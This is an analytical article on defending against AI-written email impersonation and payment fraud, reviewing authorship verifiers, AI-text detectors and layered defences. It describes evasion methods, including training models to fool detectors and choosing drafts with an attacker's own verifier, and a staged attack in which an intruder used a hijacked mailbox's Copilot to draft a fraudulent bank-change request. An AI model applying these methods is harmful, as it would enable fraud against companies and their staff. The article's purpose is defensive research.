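| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 44% |
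| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2% | 54% |

The authorship verifiers accepted 96% of GPT-4o's imitations as the employee's work, and GPTZero flagged 83% of the imitations as machine-written. At least 79% were therefore both accepted and flagged. Authorship verifiers and AI detectors can complement each other, provided that the sender does not normally write with AI.

The differences between models may reflect GPTZero more than the imitations, because Wang and colleagues suspect that it is tuned to detect OpenAI's models. Samples helped every model, however. In the follow-up test, three models continued a real email after seeing its first 50 words or first fifth, whichever was shorter. GPTZero classed 47% of these continuations as human, compared with 37% of ordinary imitations, but the authorship verifiers accepted slightly fewer of them, 91% instead of 95%.

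Informal writing was harder to disguise. Even with samples, no model got more than 19% of its blog posts past GPTZero. Choosing samples of about the same length as the target text raised the share classed as human from 11% to 52% for Reddit posts but lowered it from 37% to 24% for emails, so an attacker could not assume that a method that worked in one genre would work in another.

### Tests of newer models

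Gupta and Ishihara avoided the topic problem in Wang and colleagues' study by asking for reviews of a different type of product from those in the samples. Only Gemini 3 Pro passed their LUAR check with any regularity (32.5%), largely by copying sentences. The LUAR distances show how far off the other models were. On average, two reviews by the same ordinary reviewer were 0.197 apart, and two by different reviewers were 0.371 apart.

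| Model | Average distance from the target's reviews |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 |

As measured by LUAR, imitations by GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok were further from the target's writing than a typical stranger's review was. The models' own writing habits must have affected the measurement more than anything they copied from the samples.

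The pass rates depend heavily on the threshold, which Gupta and Ishihara set at a distance of 0.265. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, that threshold would reject about one in six genuine pairs by ordinary reviewers. Lowering this false alarm rate to 1% would require raising the threshold to about 0.36. Well over half of Gemini's imitations might then pass, and perhaps nearly half of Claude's, while most of GPT-5.2's would still fail.

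A company would not need such a loose threshold for every sender. The 100 reviewers in the experiment wrote so consistently that two reviews by the same person were only 0.131 apart on average, and never more than 0.265. The original threshold would cause few false alarms for people like them. But the reviews were about 700 words long, and few people will be as consistent in emails of 50 or 100 words.

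Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) conclude in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* that models with stronger reasoning are better at verifying authorship and worse at reproducing a person's style. They tested four models as both imitators and verifiers on presidential speeches, Quora posts and essays. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was the best verifier, with 89% accuracy. The simpler GPT-4o-mini verified authorship with 45% accuracy but produced the closest imitations.

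The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin, resting largely on the overlap in word use between imitations and originals (0.13 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for o3-mini). Nguyen and colleagues also gave o3-mini a set of imitations as if they were the author's known writing and tested whether it would attribute a genuine text to the same person. With imitations by Gemini 2.0 and some background on the author, it did so for 87% of the speeches and 71% of the essays. This is an indirect test of impersonation, and the presidents' speeches may have been in the models' training data.

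### Attackers that learn from a verifier

In all the prompting tests, the models had to imitate the target's style without information about how the verifier would judge the result. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, for example by training a model on a verifier's scores.

Training a model to improve a style score can raise the score without producing a usable imitation. Liu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite Reddit posts, rewarding it for moving towards the target's style and away from the original author's. In early runs, the model sometimes learned to write nothing, or only a few words, so they had to add a penalty for changing the length of the text. An attacker would run into the same problem and could fix it just as easily, but subtler ways of exploiting the score are harder to notice.

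In their work on four classic novelists, Liu and colleagues took more care in choosing the verifier that supplied the reward. They compared four candidates and chose the one that separated authors most widely and least often gave high scores to texts by different people, since a model in training could exploit these errors. Each model learned from a whole novel and wrote stories of about 1,500 words. The same verifier also supplied the final scores, so the results do not show whether a different one would accept the stories.

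An attacker can fine-tune a model on the target's mail without using a verifier. Zeng and Nini left fine-tuning out of their experiment because they thought it required substantial data and resources, yet Panza, the email assistant described earlier, needed only a small mailbox and a gaming graphics card. Its developers tested the emails on human readers, but not on a verifier that accepts or rejects each message. Alperin and colleagues used a separate verifier, but their attacker was GPT-2 fine-tuned on a handful of stories.

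### Why failed prompts do not prove a verifier robust

A prompting experiment measures how well a few instructions work. Calling a verifier robust means that it can withstand the best attack a capable opponent could find, and even a long list of failed prompts is limited evidence of this. Brennan and colleagues likewise concluded from their work with amateurs in 2012 that methods meant for use against adversaries need to be tested on adversarial texts. They advised against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases unless there was almost no chance that the writer had altered his style.

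Zeng and Nini describe their attacker as entry-level and list verifier feedback and fine-tuning as future work. But the unqualified wording in their paper's title, that prompted impersonation "does not Evade" verification, is broader than an experiment with one model can support. Gupta and Ishihara call for experiments that alternate between improving the imitator and improving the detector.

Simply choosing among drafts shows how much an adaptive attacker might gain. Suppose that imitations fall, on average, two standard deviations short of the defender's threshold, so that only 2.3% pass. The attacker writes 100 drafts, scores them with a verifier of his own and sends the best one. His chance of success depends on how closely the two verifiers agree:

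| Correlation between the two verifiers' scores | Chance that the chosen draft passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 1 (the same verifier) | 90% |

These figures assume that scores follow bell curves and that drafts are independent. Real drafts are not independent, so the true gains would be smaller. Still, an experiment that scores one draft per prompt would measure 2% in every row. Zeng and Nini's most elaborate method did choose among drafts, but GPT-4o made the choice by its own judgement, which may have had little to do with the verifiers' scores.

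An attacker can sometimes get the same verifier as the defender. LUAR and STAR are both free to download, so a company that uses either with its standard settings cannot assume that its verifier is secret. Training a verifier on private mail is safer, though an intruder in a hijacked mailbox has much of the same material. It is still unclear how far different verifiers agree about imitations. STAR firmly rejected texts on which AdHominem gave no clear decision, which suggests that the correlation between verifiers' scores can be well below 1.

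Gupta and Ishihara argue that simple attacks still deserve attention because criminals prefer cheap methods that need little skill, especially when the reward would not justify more work. This describes mass phishing well, but it fits payment fraud less well because one success would pay for a great deal of computing. Criminals also don't have to develop an attack themselves if someone else packages it as a tool.

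#### The missing test

None of these experiments combines a strong email imitator with an independent verifier set to a false alarm rate that a company could accept. In such a test, the attacker would have access to a mailbox, as an intruder does, and would fine-tune a current model on part of it. The model would write payment requests and other short messages that the owner never sent, and the attacker would use his own verifier to select the best drafts. A verifier not used in the attack would then judge the selected drafts.

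The test would also need controls for topic, such as genuine emails by colleagues about the same business and messages that the same model wrote without seeing the owner's mail. If the verifier accepted these controls as readily as the imitations, copying the owner's style would not have helped the attacker. After each round, the defender could retrain the verifier on the imitations it accepted, and the attacker could respond.

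Researchers should set the threshold using the owners' genuine mail, which takes more messages than most of these studies used. To show with 95% confidence that a check flags no more than 1 genuine message in 1,000, they would need to test about 3,000 genuine messages not used in training and get no false alarms. The largest Enron mailbox in the Panza study held 742 emails. If researchers kept back a fifth of each mailbox for testing, as Panza's developers did, they would need about 20 mailboxes of that size.

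## Machine-written text as a warning sign when honest senders use AI too

A verifier can reject an imitation simply because the text has features typical of machine writing, regardless of whom it imitates. This probably happened in Zeng and Nini's experiment, where LUAR, STAR and, on Enron email, n-gram tracing rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. This helps a company only if machine writing is much rarer in its genuine mail than in fraudulent mail.

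### Less repetition than in human writing

To find out why some verifiers did so well, Zeng and Nini used three measures of how varied the imitations were. They cut all the texts to the same length because longer texts repeat more words.

The type–token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "Please send the file and then send the invoice" has seven different words out of nine, a ratio of 0.78. "Please send the file and then forward our invoice" repeats nothing, so its ratio is 1.

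Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a word picked at random from the text:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each distinct word's share of the text. The sentence that repeats "send" and "the" has an entropy of 2.73 bits, and the one without repetition has 3.17.

Compressed size is the number of bytes left after a program such as zip shrinks the text. The program stores a repeated phrase once and refers back to it after that. If someone writes "let me know if you have any questions" twice, the second copy adds 37 characters to the email but only a few bytes to the compressed file.

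GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the targets' own writing on all three measures, in emails, text messages and tweets. The measures overlap heavily, so together they mostly show that the model repeated itself less than the people it imitated. That could explain the n-gram tracing result, since many of the character sequences this method looks for come from a writer's stock phrases. The explanation is less certain for LUAR and STAR, because their embeddings are hard to interpret.

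The size of the gap may be specific to this experiment. Each genre had a single source text, and if that text had an unusually rich vocabulary, it would have raised all the scores. Zeng and Nini also left the model's randomness settings at their defaults, which they note affect how varied its output is.

### Each model's own habits

Gupta and Ishihara found a similar lack of repetition in some newer models but not in others. They counted sentences that shared much of their phrasing with the reviewer's other texts. The reviewers wrote 115 such sentences. With the simpler prompt, GPT-5.2 produced 14 and Claude Opus 4.5 24, but Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 came close to the reviewers' total, with 95 and 98. Gemini 3 Pro, which copied heavily, produced 2,037.

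The models also had recognisable styles of their own. When Gupta and Ishihara plotted the LUAR embeddings of all the reviews, each model's reviews formed a cluster, even though the model imitated 100 different people. Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro overlapped substantially.

They then trained a classifier to attribute each review to a person or to one of the six models, and tested it on reviewers it had not seen in training. It was right about 87% of the time with either simple word counts or LUAR embeddings, while guessing would be right 14% of the time. It recognised over 95% of the human reviews. It did worst on Gemini, the best imitator, identifying fewer than 74% of its reviews and labelling many of the rest as human.

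Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the most useful words for telling the sources apart. Several appear twice in the list of the top 20 features, probably because some sources used straight apostrophes and others curly ones. If so, part of the classifier's accuracy depends on a typographical detail that a mail program may change automatically.

### How durable the fingerprint is

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tested whether training a model to fool detectors removes these habits. They compared two detectors. FastDetectGPT examines how predictable the words are to a language model, and StyleDetect compares a text's style embedding with those of 100 known machine-written texts. The table shows the area under the ROC curve as a percentage, where 50 is no better than guessing.

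| Model that wrote the Reddit comments | FastDetectGPT | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 65 | 97 |
| Model trained to fool FastDetectGPT | 35 | 96 |
| Model trained to fool StyleDetect | 65 | 96 |

After the model was trained against FastDetectGPT, that detector rated its comments as more human than real people's, but StyleDetect still recognised them as machine-written. StyleDetect had examples from the same models before this training, but they don't explain its success, because a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning instead of style scored only 64 to 67.

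Rivera Soto and colleagues think style is hard to disguise because there is no general human style to aim for. A model that learns only to seem less like a machine does not end up writing like any particular person. They therefore built a rewriting program to both avoid detection and match one chosen person's style. None of the detectors could reliably distinguish a single one of the program's rewrites from human writing. Averaging the detectors' scores over several texts made the difference detectable again. Five texts were enough for blog posts, but the program's Reddit rewrites were still hard to detect with as many as 50.

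This is a problem for email checks, because an attacker who impersonates a mailbox's owner is already trying to match one person's style. Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging a source by many texts, and note that universities and websites often hold many from each person. But a hijacked mailbox may contain only one message from the intruder, and averaging it with the owner's messages would hide it.

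The fingerprint may also fade without any effort by attackers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) links it partly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. The study found that adjusting a model as it runs can make its text harder to detect, and suggests that detectors may rely partly on quirks left by post-training. Developers who think customers dislike those quirks have a commercial reason to remove them. Fine-tuning already hid most of Chakrabarty and colleagues' literary imitations from a detector.

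Security companies treat machine-written text as a warning sign anyway. Dedenok (2026), in *Combating AI-powered BEC attacks*, describes a mail filter from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that looks for signs of machine writing together with phrases typical of payment fraud. He reasons that criminals take the easiest path and use the most widely available models, which is plausible, but honest employees use those models too. Dedenok gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the filter blocks their mail.

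### How much honest writing involves AI

About a quarter to a third of American workers use AI for writing. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, an article for the polling company Gallup, reports that 52% used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026 and that 51% of those used it for writing and editing, which is about 27% of all workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts the share who have used it at work to write communications, documentation or instructions at 32%. Both surveys count people, and may count someone who tried an assistant once the same as someone who uses it for every reply, so they do not show what share of email is machine-written.

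Much of what AI assistants write probably reaches the recipient with little or no editing. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. The survey covered ten tasks, including data analysis and record-keeping, so the figure for email may differ.

Studies of published text show how much the share varies by type of writing:

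- **Press releases:** Use rose sharply after the launch of ChatGPT, according to *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the study's figure for one distributor, Newswire, as about 24%. The method also attributed 2–3% of older releases to AI, which must be false alarms.
- **Web pages:** Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026.
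- **Astronomy papers:** The share with traces of a language model rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026, as estimated in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026). This counts papers whose authors used a model only to correct the grammar of one section.

None of these figures can substitute for data on private business mail. But the astronomy result shows that a feature that once marked writing as unusual can become normal within two years, which is less time than many companies keep a security product.

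AI editing also makes different people's writing more alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and varied. The models changed the essays much more and in similar ways, making them unlike any of the human-written essays, even when asked for minimal edits.

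That comparison mainly measures meaning, but the models also changed vocabulary, grammar and tone, roughly doubling the amount of emotional language. In one example sentence, a model asked only to correct grammar replaced "perks" and "cons" with "benefits" and "drawbacks" and deleted "perhaps", removing three of the student's word choices that a style check could have used. It also reversed the student's comparison, so the sentence no longer supported its conclusion.

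In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on a model were more likely to say their essay was not in their own voice. Essays are longer and more formal than most email, so the effect may be smaller for a two-line reply.

### What the sign is worth

Suppose that 90% of impersonations and 40% of genuine messages are machine-written. Machine writing then has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25. If 10 messages in a million are impersonations, learning that a message is machine-written raises the chance that it is an impersonation to about 22 in a million. Among those million messages, a filter that stopped every machine-written one would stop 9 impersonations and about 400,000 genuine messages.

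The table shows how the value of the warning sign changes with the share of genuine mail that is machine-written, assuming that 90% of fraudulent mail is machine-written.

| Genuine mail that is machine-written | Likelihood ratio of machine writing | Likelihood ratio of human writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

If 40% of honest messages are machine-written, human writing is stronger evidence that a message is genuine than machine writing is that it is fraudulent. Human writing cuts the odds of fraud to a sixth, while machine writing slightly more than doubles them. But attackers could more easily get past a filter that trusted human-sounding messages by writing their own emails or disguising machine-written ones.

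A better detector can't solve this problem. With GPTZero's error rates in Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on Enron email, the likelihood ratio in the example would be 2.22, compared with 2.25 for a perfect detector. Even if all fraudulent mail were machine-written, the ratio would reach only 2.5. If criminals used AI less than honest senders, machine writing would be evidence that a message was genuine.

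The sign is stronger for some senders than for others. If an employee uses AI for 1% of her messages, a machine-written email from her account still has a likelihood ratio of 90. For a colleague who uses it for nearly everything, the ratio is close to 1. Executives may be more like the colleague. In a survey for Omni Calculator's *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?*, 52% of senior leaders said they used AI for work communication several times a day, compared with 22% of employees without management duties. The sign may therefore be weakest for the people who are most useful to impersonate.

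A company that combines an AI detector with a style score also risks counting the same evidence twice. If LUAR scores a message as suspicious because it reads like machine writing, a flag from the AI detector adds little new evidence. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would then make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### False alarms first, then a blurred profile

When a sender starts using an assistant, her new messages depart from a profile built on her old ones. Suppose her unassisted emails average 0 on some measure of style, with a standard deviation of 1, while her assistant's drafts average 3 with the same spread. A check that flags anything more than 3 standard deviations from her unassisted average will flag 0.27% of her unassisted emails and half of her assisted ones. If she sends 33 emails a day and uses the assistant for half of them, false alarms rise from about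 one every 11 working days to about eight a day. When a company gives everyone an assistant in the same week, false alarms rise across the whole staff at once.

The alarms become less frequent as the profile takes in the new messages, but the check also becomes less useful. If the profile covers her last 1,000 emails, after about six working weeks it will contain only mail from the new period. Her average is then 1.5 and the standard deviation about 1.8, so the check accepts anything between −3.9 and 6.9. It passes practically every draft by the same assistant, including those an intruder requests. It is also worse at detecting impostors who write without AI. For an impostor whose messages average −4, the detection rate falls from 84% to 54%.

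Updating the sender's style profile faster shortens the period of false alarms, but it also makes the profile less specific to that sender sooner. Neither fast nor slow updating restores the old accuracy, because the sender's genuine mail now varies more.

Verifiers that compare a sender with her colleagues fail in a less misleading way than checks that measure only the distance from her profile. If the whole office uses one assistant, the phrases it often produces are about as common in her colleagues' mail as in hers. LambdaG would therefore give those phrases a likelihood ratio of about 1, which is weak evidence either way, whereas a check based only on her profile would report a close match. The colleagues' mail must date from after the office adopted the assistant, because otherwise the assistant's phrases will seem distinctive of her.

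An assistant that learned its user's tone would cause fewer false alarms. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that assistants such as Gemini in Gmail already draft, revise and rephrase sensitive business messages. Panza can already come close to its user's style. But copying the user more closely also makes an assistant more useful to anyone who breaks into the user's account.

### An intruder with the owner's own assistant

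In 2026, the security company Barracuda demonstrated an attack in which the intruder needed no language model of their own. Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) links the research to that year's Black Hat USA security conference. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test that began inside one employee's hijacked mailbox, which included Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

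The testers used Copilot to find out who ran the company and to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style, based on their existing conversation. The message let the testers take over the chief executive's account, where Copilot summarised recent financial emails and found a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafted a request to the finance team, in the chief executive's usual tone, to change the recipient's bank details. In the scenario, the finance team made the change and sent the money.

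The staged request came from the real mailbox, passed every authentication check and mentioned a real payment. Barracuda concludes that traditional email security had nothing to flag. It also says the message matched the chief executive's usual tone, but does not report testing this with a verifier. Panza's developers got poor style matches from ordinary models given a user's past mail, so a verifier might have detected a difference. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, and a staged test cannot show how often criminals use this method.

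The test is still the hardest case for a style check because the attacker has the same tools as the owner. If the chief executive normally writes with Copilot, his genuine messages and the intruder's come from the same model, which draws on the same mailbox. How well Copilot copies his unaided style doesn't matter, since his profile already contains Copilot's version of it. Only the instructions differ, and a short request for new bank details may show little trace of who gave them. If he never writes with Copilot, its style would still stand out.

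Barracuda believes the assistant gives an intruder no new access but lets him exploit his existing access much faster. A fraudster could always read old emails to learn about pending payments and how the owner writes. With an assistant, he can learn both before anyone notices the break-in.

### Separate profiles and composition records

One remedy is to keep separate profiles for a sender's assisted and unassisted mail. This keeps the assistant's writing out of the profile of her unaided style and prevents many of the false alarms that follow when she starts using AI. It helps most with people who seldom use AI. If an employee uses it for 5% of her messages, and 90% of fraudulent messages are machine-written, then classifying a message as assisted gives a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of fraud, before the check compares the message's style with her assisted profile.

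An intruder can choose which profile to match, as with separate profiles for human assistants. Suppose a check detects 80% of imitations of the owner's unassisted writing but only 20% of those produced with her own assistant. An intruder who knows this will use the assistant, so the check will detect only 20% of his imitations, however good the other profile is. The company also has to decide which profile each message belongs to, and a single email may contain a paragraph the sender typed, another the assistant drafted and a third it only corrected.

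A mail program could record which passages the sender typed, which she pasted and which an assistant generated, along with the instructions she gave it. This would be more reliable than guessing from the prose how the message was written, and the instructions might be more informative than the email itself. For example, a request to imitate the mailbox owner's natural style in a message to someone she writes to every day might suggest an impostor, because the owner has little reason to ask for that, although some honest users surely do.

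Such records have much the same limit as a DKIM signature. They can prove that Copilot generated a message inside the chief executive's account, but not that the chief executive asked for it. Text written with an outside chatbot would appear only as pasted, as would text from an honest employee's notes. An employer would have to store the records where an intruder with the account owner's password could not alter them. The records would also let the employer see abandoned drafts and private requests for help with wording, so it would need strict rules on who could read them.

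A company that keeps its style check can measure how much protection it has lost. It can have its own assistant write test messages from each employee's mailbox, as an intruder would, and count how many the check flags at its normal threshold. If the check accepts nearly all of an employee's test messages, it no longer protects that employee against an intruder who uses the same assistant, even if it has stopped producing false alarms.

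## Combining style with evidence the attacker's text cannot supply

An intruder who writes with the mailbox owner's own assistant can produce almost any wording needed to pass a style check. He has less control over where he logs in from, which bank accounts the company has paid before, and who answers when an employee phones the supposed sender. A company can combine this evidence with the style score, giving the most weight to whatever is hardest to fake.

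### Signals ranked by the attacker's control

The table starts with what an intruder in a hijacked mailbox controls completely.

| Signal | What the intruder can do | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Choose every word | Only his skill at imitation |
| Sending time | Wait for the owner's usual hours | Losing access before he sends |
| Recipients | Write to anyone | Mass attacks need many recipients |
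| Login records | Connect from the owner's city | He rarely has the owner's own device |
| Past correspondence | Read, quote and continue it | Other people keep their own copies |
| Payment history | Read invoices and wait for a real payment | The money must go to an account he can use |
| Call to a known number | Very little | The real person answers |

Sending time is weak evidence of impersonation. In 2019, Ho and colleagues examined 180 phishing incidents from hijacked business accounts, and all but three happened on a working day. In 147 incidents, the attacker's sending times looked like a random draw from the owner's usual hours. In another 18, they fell outside those hours, and the remaining 15 incidents involved accounts that had sent nothing for a month. The attacks date from 2018, so these results did not depend on modern language models.

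Login records are better evidence, but an intruder who has infected the owner's laptop can connect from it and look normal. His actions in the account may still reveal the intrusion. For example, Cidon and colleagues mention new mailbox rules that delete outgoing mail, which can hide a fraud from the owner.

Past correspondence helps both attackers and defenders. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) points out that a hijacked business account gives the attacker sensitive company data and an identity he can use against other employees. He can also continue a real conversation with a supplier. Defenders can check whether a supplier has written before, because the attacker can't create a history that doesn't exist.

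Payment history is harder to get around. To steal a bank transfer, an attacker posing as a supplier has to name an account he can draw on, and the company has almost certainly never paid the supplier through that account. Genuine suppliers also change banks, so a new account is a reason to check but doesn't prove fraud.

### BEC-Guard: the sender first, then the text

BEC-Guard, the detector that Cidon and colleagues built at Barracuda Networks, is designed to detect outsiders posing as employees. Its first stage uses only the sender and recipient details. It checks whether the sender's address belongs to the company, whether replies go to a different address, and how often the sender's name and address have appeared together. It also takes into account how common the name is, because a second "Jane Smith" may be another person.

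The second stage examines only the messages that the first flags. If a message contains a link, a classifier checks the linked site's popularity and age. Otherwise, a text classifier removes greetings, signatures, names and common function words, then compares the remaining words with those in known attacks. Nearly all of the phrases that best indicate an attack, such as "urgent response", express urgency.

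This cleaning removes much of what a style check would measure. Cidon and colleagues recognised that an odd writing style could expose an impostor, but chose not to rely on it because many attackers take great care to seem legitimate.

They evaluated the system using 200 million emails from June 2018, in which they had identified 4,221 attacks. They trained the classifiers on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

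| | Precision | False alarm rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 | 100% |
| Both stages | 98.2% | 1 in 5.3 million | 96.9% |

The last false alarm rate appears to be about half what it should be. Catching 96.9% of some 2,110 attacks with 98.2% precision implies about 37 false alarms in 100 million emails, or 1 in 2.7 million. That rate would still be well below the designers' target of one in a million.

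The 100% figure is partly circular, because Cidon and colleagues found the attacks by searching for the same kinds of sender details that the first stage uses. They also checked a month of mail at five organisations that had reported missed attacks, where BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks and missed five, two of which impersonated people outside the company.

Language models threaten the second stage, which examines the text, more than the first, which checks the sender's address. One attack got through because it asked for gift cards, which no attack in the training data had done, and a language model can reword a request endlessly. Rewording doesn't make an unfamiliar address familiar. But messages from a hijacked mailbox come from the right address, so they would pass the first stage and never reach the second. Barracuda uses other detectors for those messages.

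### PiMRef: checking who the sender claims to be

PiMRef, a research system, checks whether a sender's domain is one that the organisation they claim to represent really uses. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of an invitation that claims to be from the computer security conference ACM CCS but comes from a "ccs.xyz" address. The attacker cannot fix this mismatch by writing a better invitation.

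PiMRef first converts the email to an image and reads the text back from it, which defeats tricks with invisible characters. A small language model then marks phrases that name the sender's organisation or tell the reader to do something, such as click a link or reply. PiMRef looks up the organisation in a list of 3,650 identities and 4,536 domains, allowing for misspelt names. If the sender claims to be a colleague, it checks that sender and recipient share a domain. It raises an alarm only if the domain is wrong and the email asks for action.

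An AI agent built the list by searching organisations' websites for contact addresses, which took about seven minutes per organisation. In a sample of 100, 97% of the domains it found were correct, and it found 93% of the domains it should have. Checking an email against the finished list takes about 0.05 seconds.

| Test emails | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from one public collection | 2,103 | 1.2% |
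| Genuine, from seven public collections | 90,155 | 0.28% |
| Phishing from 2015 to 2023 | 2,053 | 91% |
| Phishing from 2023 and 2024 | 794 | 93% |
| Phishing written by a language model for 681 researchers | 14,672 | 86% |
| Phishing from a university's spam feed | 1,868 | 81% |
| Phishing sent to a decoy address | 70 | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 0.81% for the first row, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to a rival filter, SpamAssassin.)

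The emails written for researchers are the most relevant test because a language model tailored each one to its target's public profile. Two widely used spam filters caught under 0.3% of them. When GPT-4o rearranged 500 of these emails, PiMRef still caught 81%. It also raised no false alarms on 500 genuine emails that GPT-4o had rewritten to resemble the phishing emails.

A trial on three volunteers' mail shows how much precision depends on the base rate. PiMRef's precision was 90.3%, which corresponds to 93 correct alarms and 10 false ones among 9,369 emails. But the researchers had planted 87 of the phishing emails. With only the six real ones, precision would have been 6 correct alarms out of 16, or 38%.

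Many false alarms came from organisations that send mail through a third party, as when a contractor delivers a newsletter for the US Internal Revenue Service. Exempting the ten busiest senders of this kind would have removed 216 of the 250 false alarms in the largest test.

An attacker can evade PiMRef's check by not naming an organisation, though Liu and colleagues expect vague emails to convince fewer people. An attacker can also write from a hijacked account, because the claimed identity then matches the domain. For hijacked accounts, Liu and colleagues recommend checking the sender's history and adding controls to the payment process, neither of which PiMRef provides.

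### Attacks from hijacked accounts

Ho and colleagues' 2019 detector looked for phishing sent from real employees' accounts, so it could not rely on a wrong sender address. It used the number of recipients, how much that group differed from any group colleagues had written to in the past month, the presence of about 150 phrases common in phishing, and how rare the linked websites were. It caught 96 of 110 known incidents in four months of mail, including 49 that nobody had reported. The rarity of the link and the number of recipients contributed most to detection.

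The detector succeeded because these attackers wanted to reach many people. In the mail used for training, 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing to at least 25 people. Few attackers used what they could read in the mailbox. Only 7% of incidents included anything specific to the recipient or the company. Apart from names and unusual words, every phishing email used words from the same set of 444 English words.

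An attacker could avoid detection by writing to fewer people, but would probably hijack fewer accounts. The researchers estimate that the typical successful attacker gained one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted. A payment fraudster doesn't need many recipients. He can write to one person in the accounts department, include no link, and have the account owner's AI assistant find a real invoice to mention. The company needs evidence from outside the email to detect this kind of fraud.

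### Adding up the evidence

If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds of fraud by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × style ratio × bank ratio × login ratio

In this illustrative example, the odds before looking at any evidence are 1 to 100,000. The message departs from the owner's style, gives new bank details and follows an unusual login.

| Signal | Share of impersonations with it | Share of genuine messages with it | Likelihood ratio |
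|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Changed bank details | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Unusual login | 50% | 1% | 50 |

The three ratios multiply to 200,000, which raises the odds of fraud to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If the attacker imitates the owner so well that the style score carries no information, the style ratio falls to 1 and the odds of fraud fall to 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance.

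The company should probably stop the message in both cases. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost $6 and a missed impersonation cost $6,000, so stopping a message was worthwhile whenever the odds of fraud were above 1 to 1,000. The imitation lowers the company's estimate of those odds by a factor of 20 but doesn't change what the company should do.

Style matters more when the other evidence is weak. Suppose a message follows an unusual login but only asks whether the recipient is at her desk. The login alone raises the odds of impersonation to 1 to 2,000, which is too low to act on. An unusual style would raise them to 1 to 100, but an attacker who imitates the sender well avoids that increase, and the message gets through.

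A style check can also do harm if the company treats a close match as reassuring. Suppose it estimated the ratios from clumsy impostors, so a close match has a ratio of 0.1. A skilled imitation would then lower the odds of impersonation in the first example from 1:10 to 1:100. The company can prevent this by never letting the style ratio fall below 1.

#### When the signals overlap

As with an AI detector and a style score, multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice if the signals have a common cause. An owner who is travelling may log in from a hotel and also write shorter messages on her phone. Suppose 20% of her messages after unusual logins have an unusual style, compared with 2% of all her mail. The style ratio after such a login is then only 2 (40% divided by 20%), and the final odds are 1 to 5 instead of 2 to 1. The error is largest on days when her behaviour is unusual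 for innocent reasons.

Ho and colleagues' detector, for example, measured how rare a linked website was both on the internet generally and in the company's own mail. Sites that were rare on one measure were almost always rare on the other, so the trained classifier gave rarity in company mail a weight of only 0.01 out of 1. Multiplying separate ratios for the two measures would have counted the same evidence twice.

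BEC-Guard avoids the problem by testing its second stage only on messages that the first has flagged. Based on the published precision figures, the second stage multiplies the odds of an attack by about 400, which already accounts for any overlap with the sender details. A company could do the same for style by measuring the style ratio among payment requests that follow unusual logins. But it would need many examples of such fraud, and only 12 of the 154 hijacked accounts in the 2019 study sent a fake payment request or a malicious attachment.

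Defences can fail together too. An intruder who controls the owner's laptop gets a normal login and her writing assistant at once.

### The dispute over behavioural detection

Email security companies disagree about how useful a sender's past behaviour still is. Proofpoint, one of the largest, argued in October 2026 that language models are erasing the signs that behavioural filters look for. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes its main example. One attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company, each time from a different account and about a different property, and ended every conversation by asking the agent to join a video meeting. The filter had no history for any of the senders and no repeated wording to match. Proofpoint concludes that filters should look at intent, meaning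 what the sender wants the reader to do.

The example shows that behavioural profiles are of little use against strangers, but it does not test them on a hijacked mailbox with years of history. The article also cites more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 that involved AI, only 135 of which concerned business email compromise.

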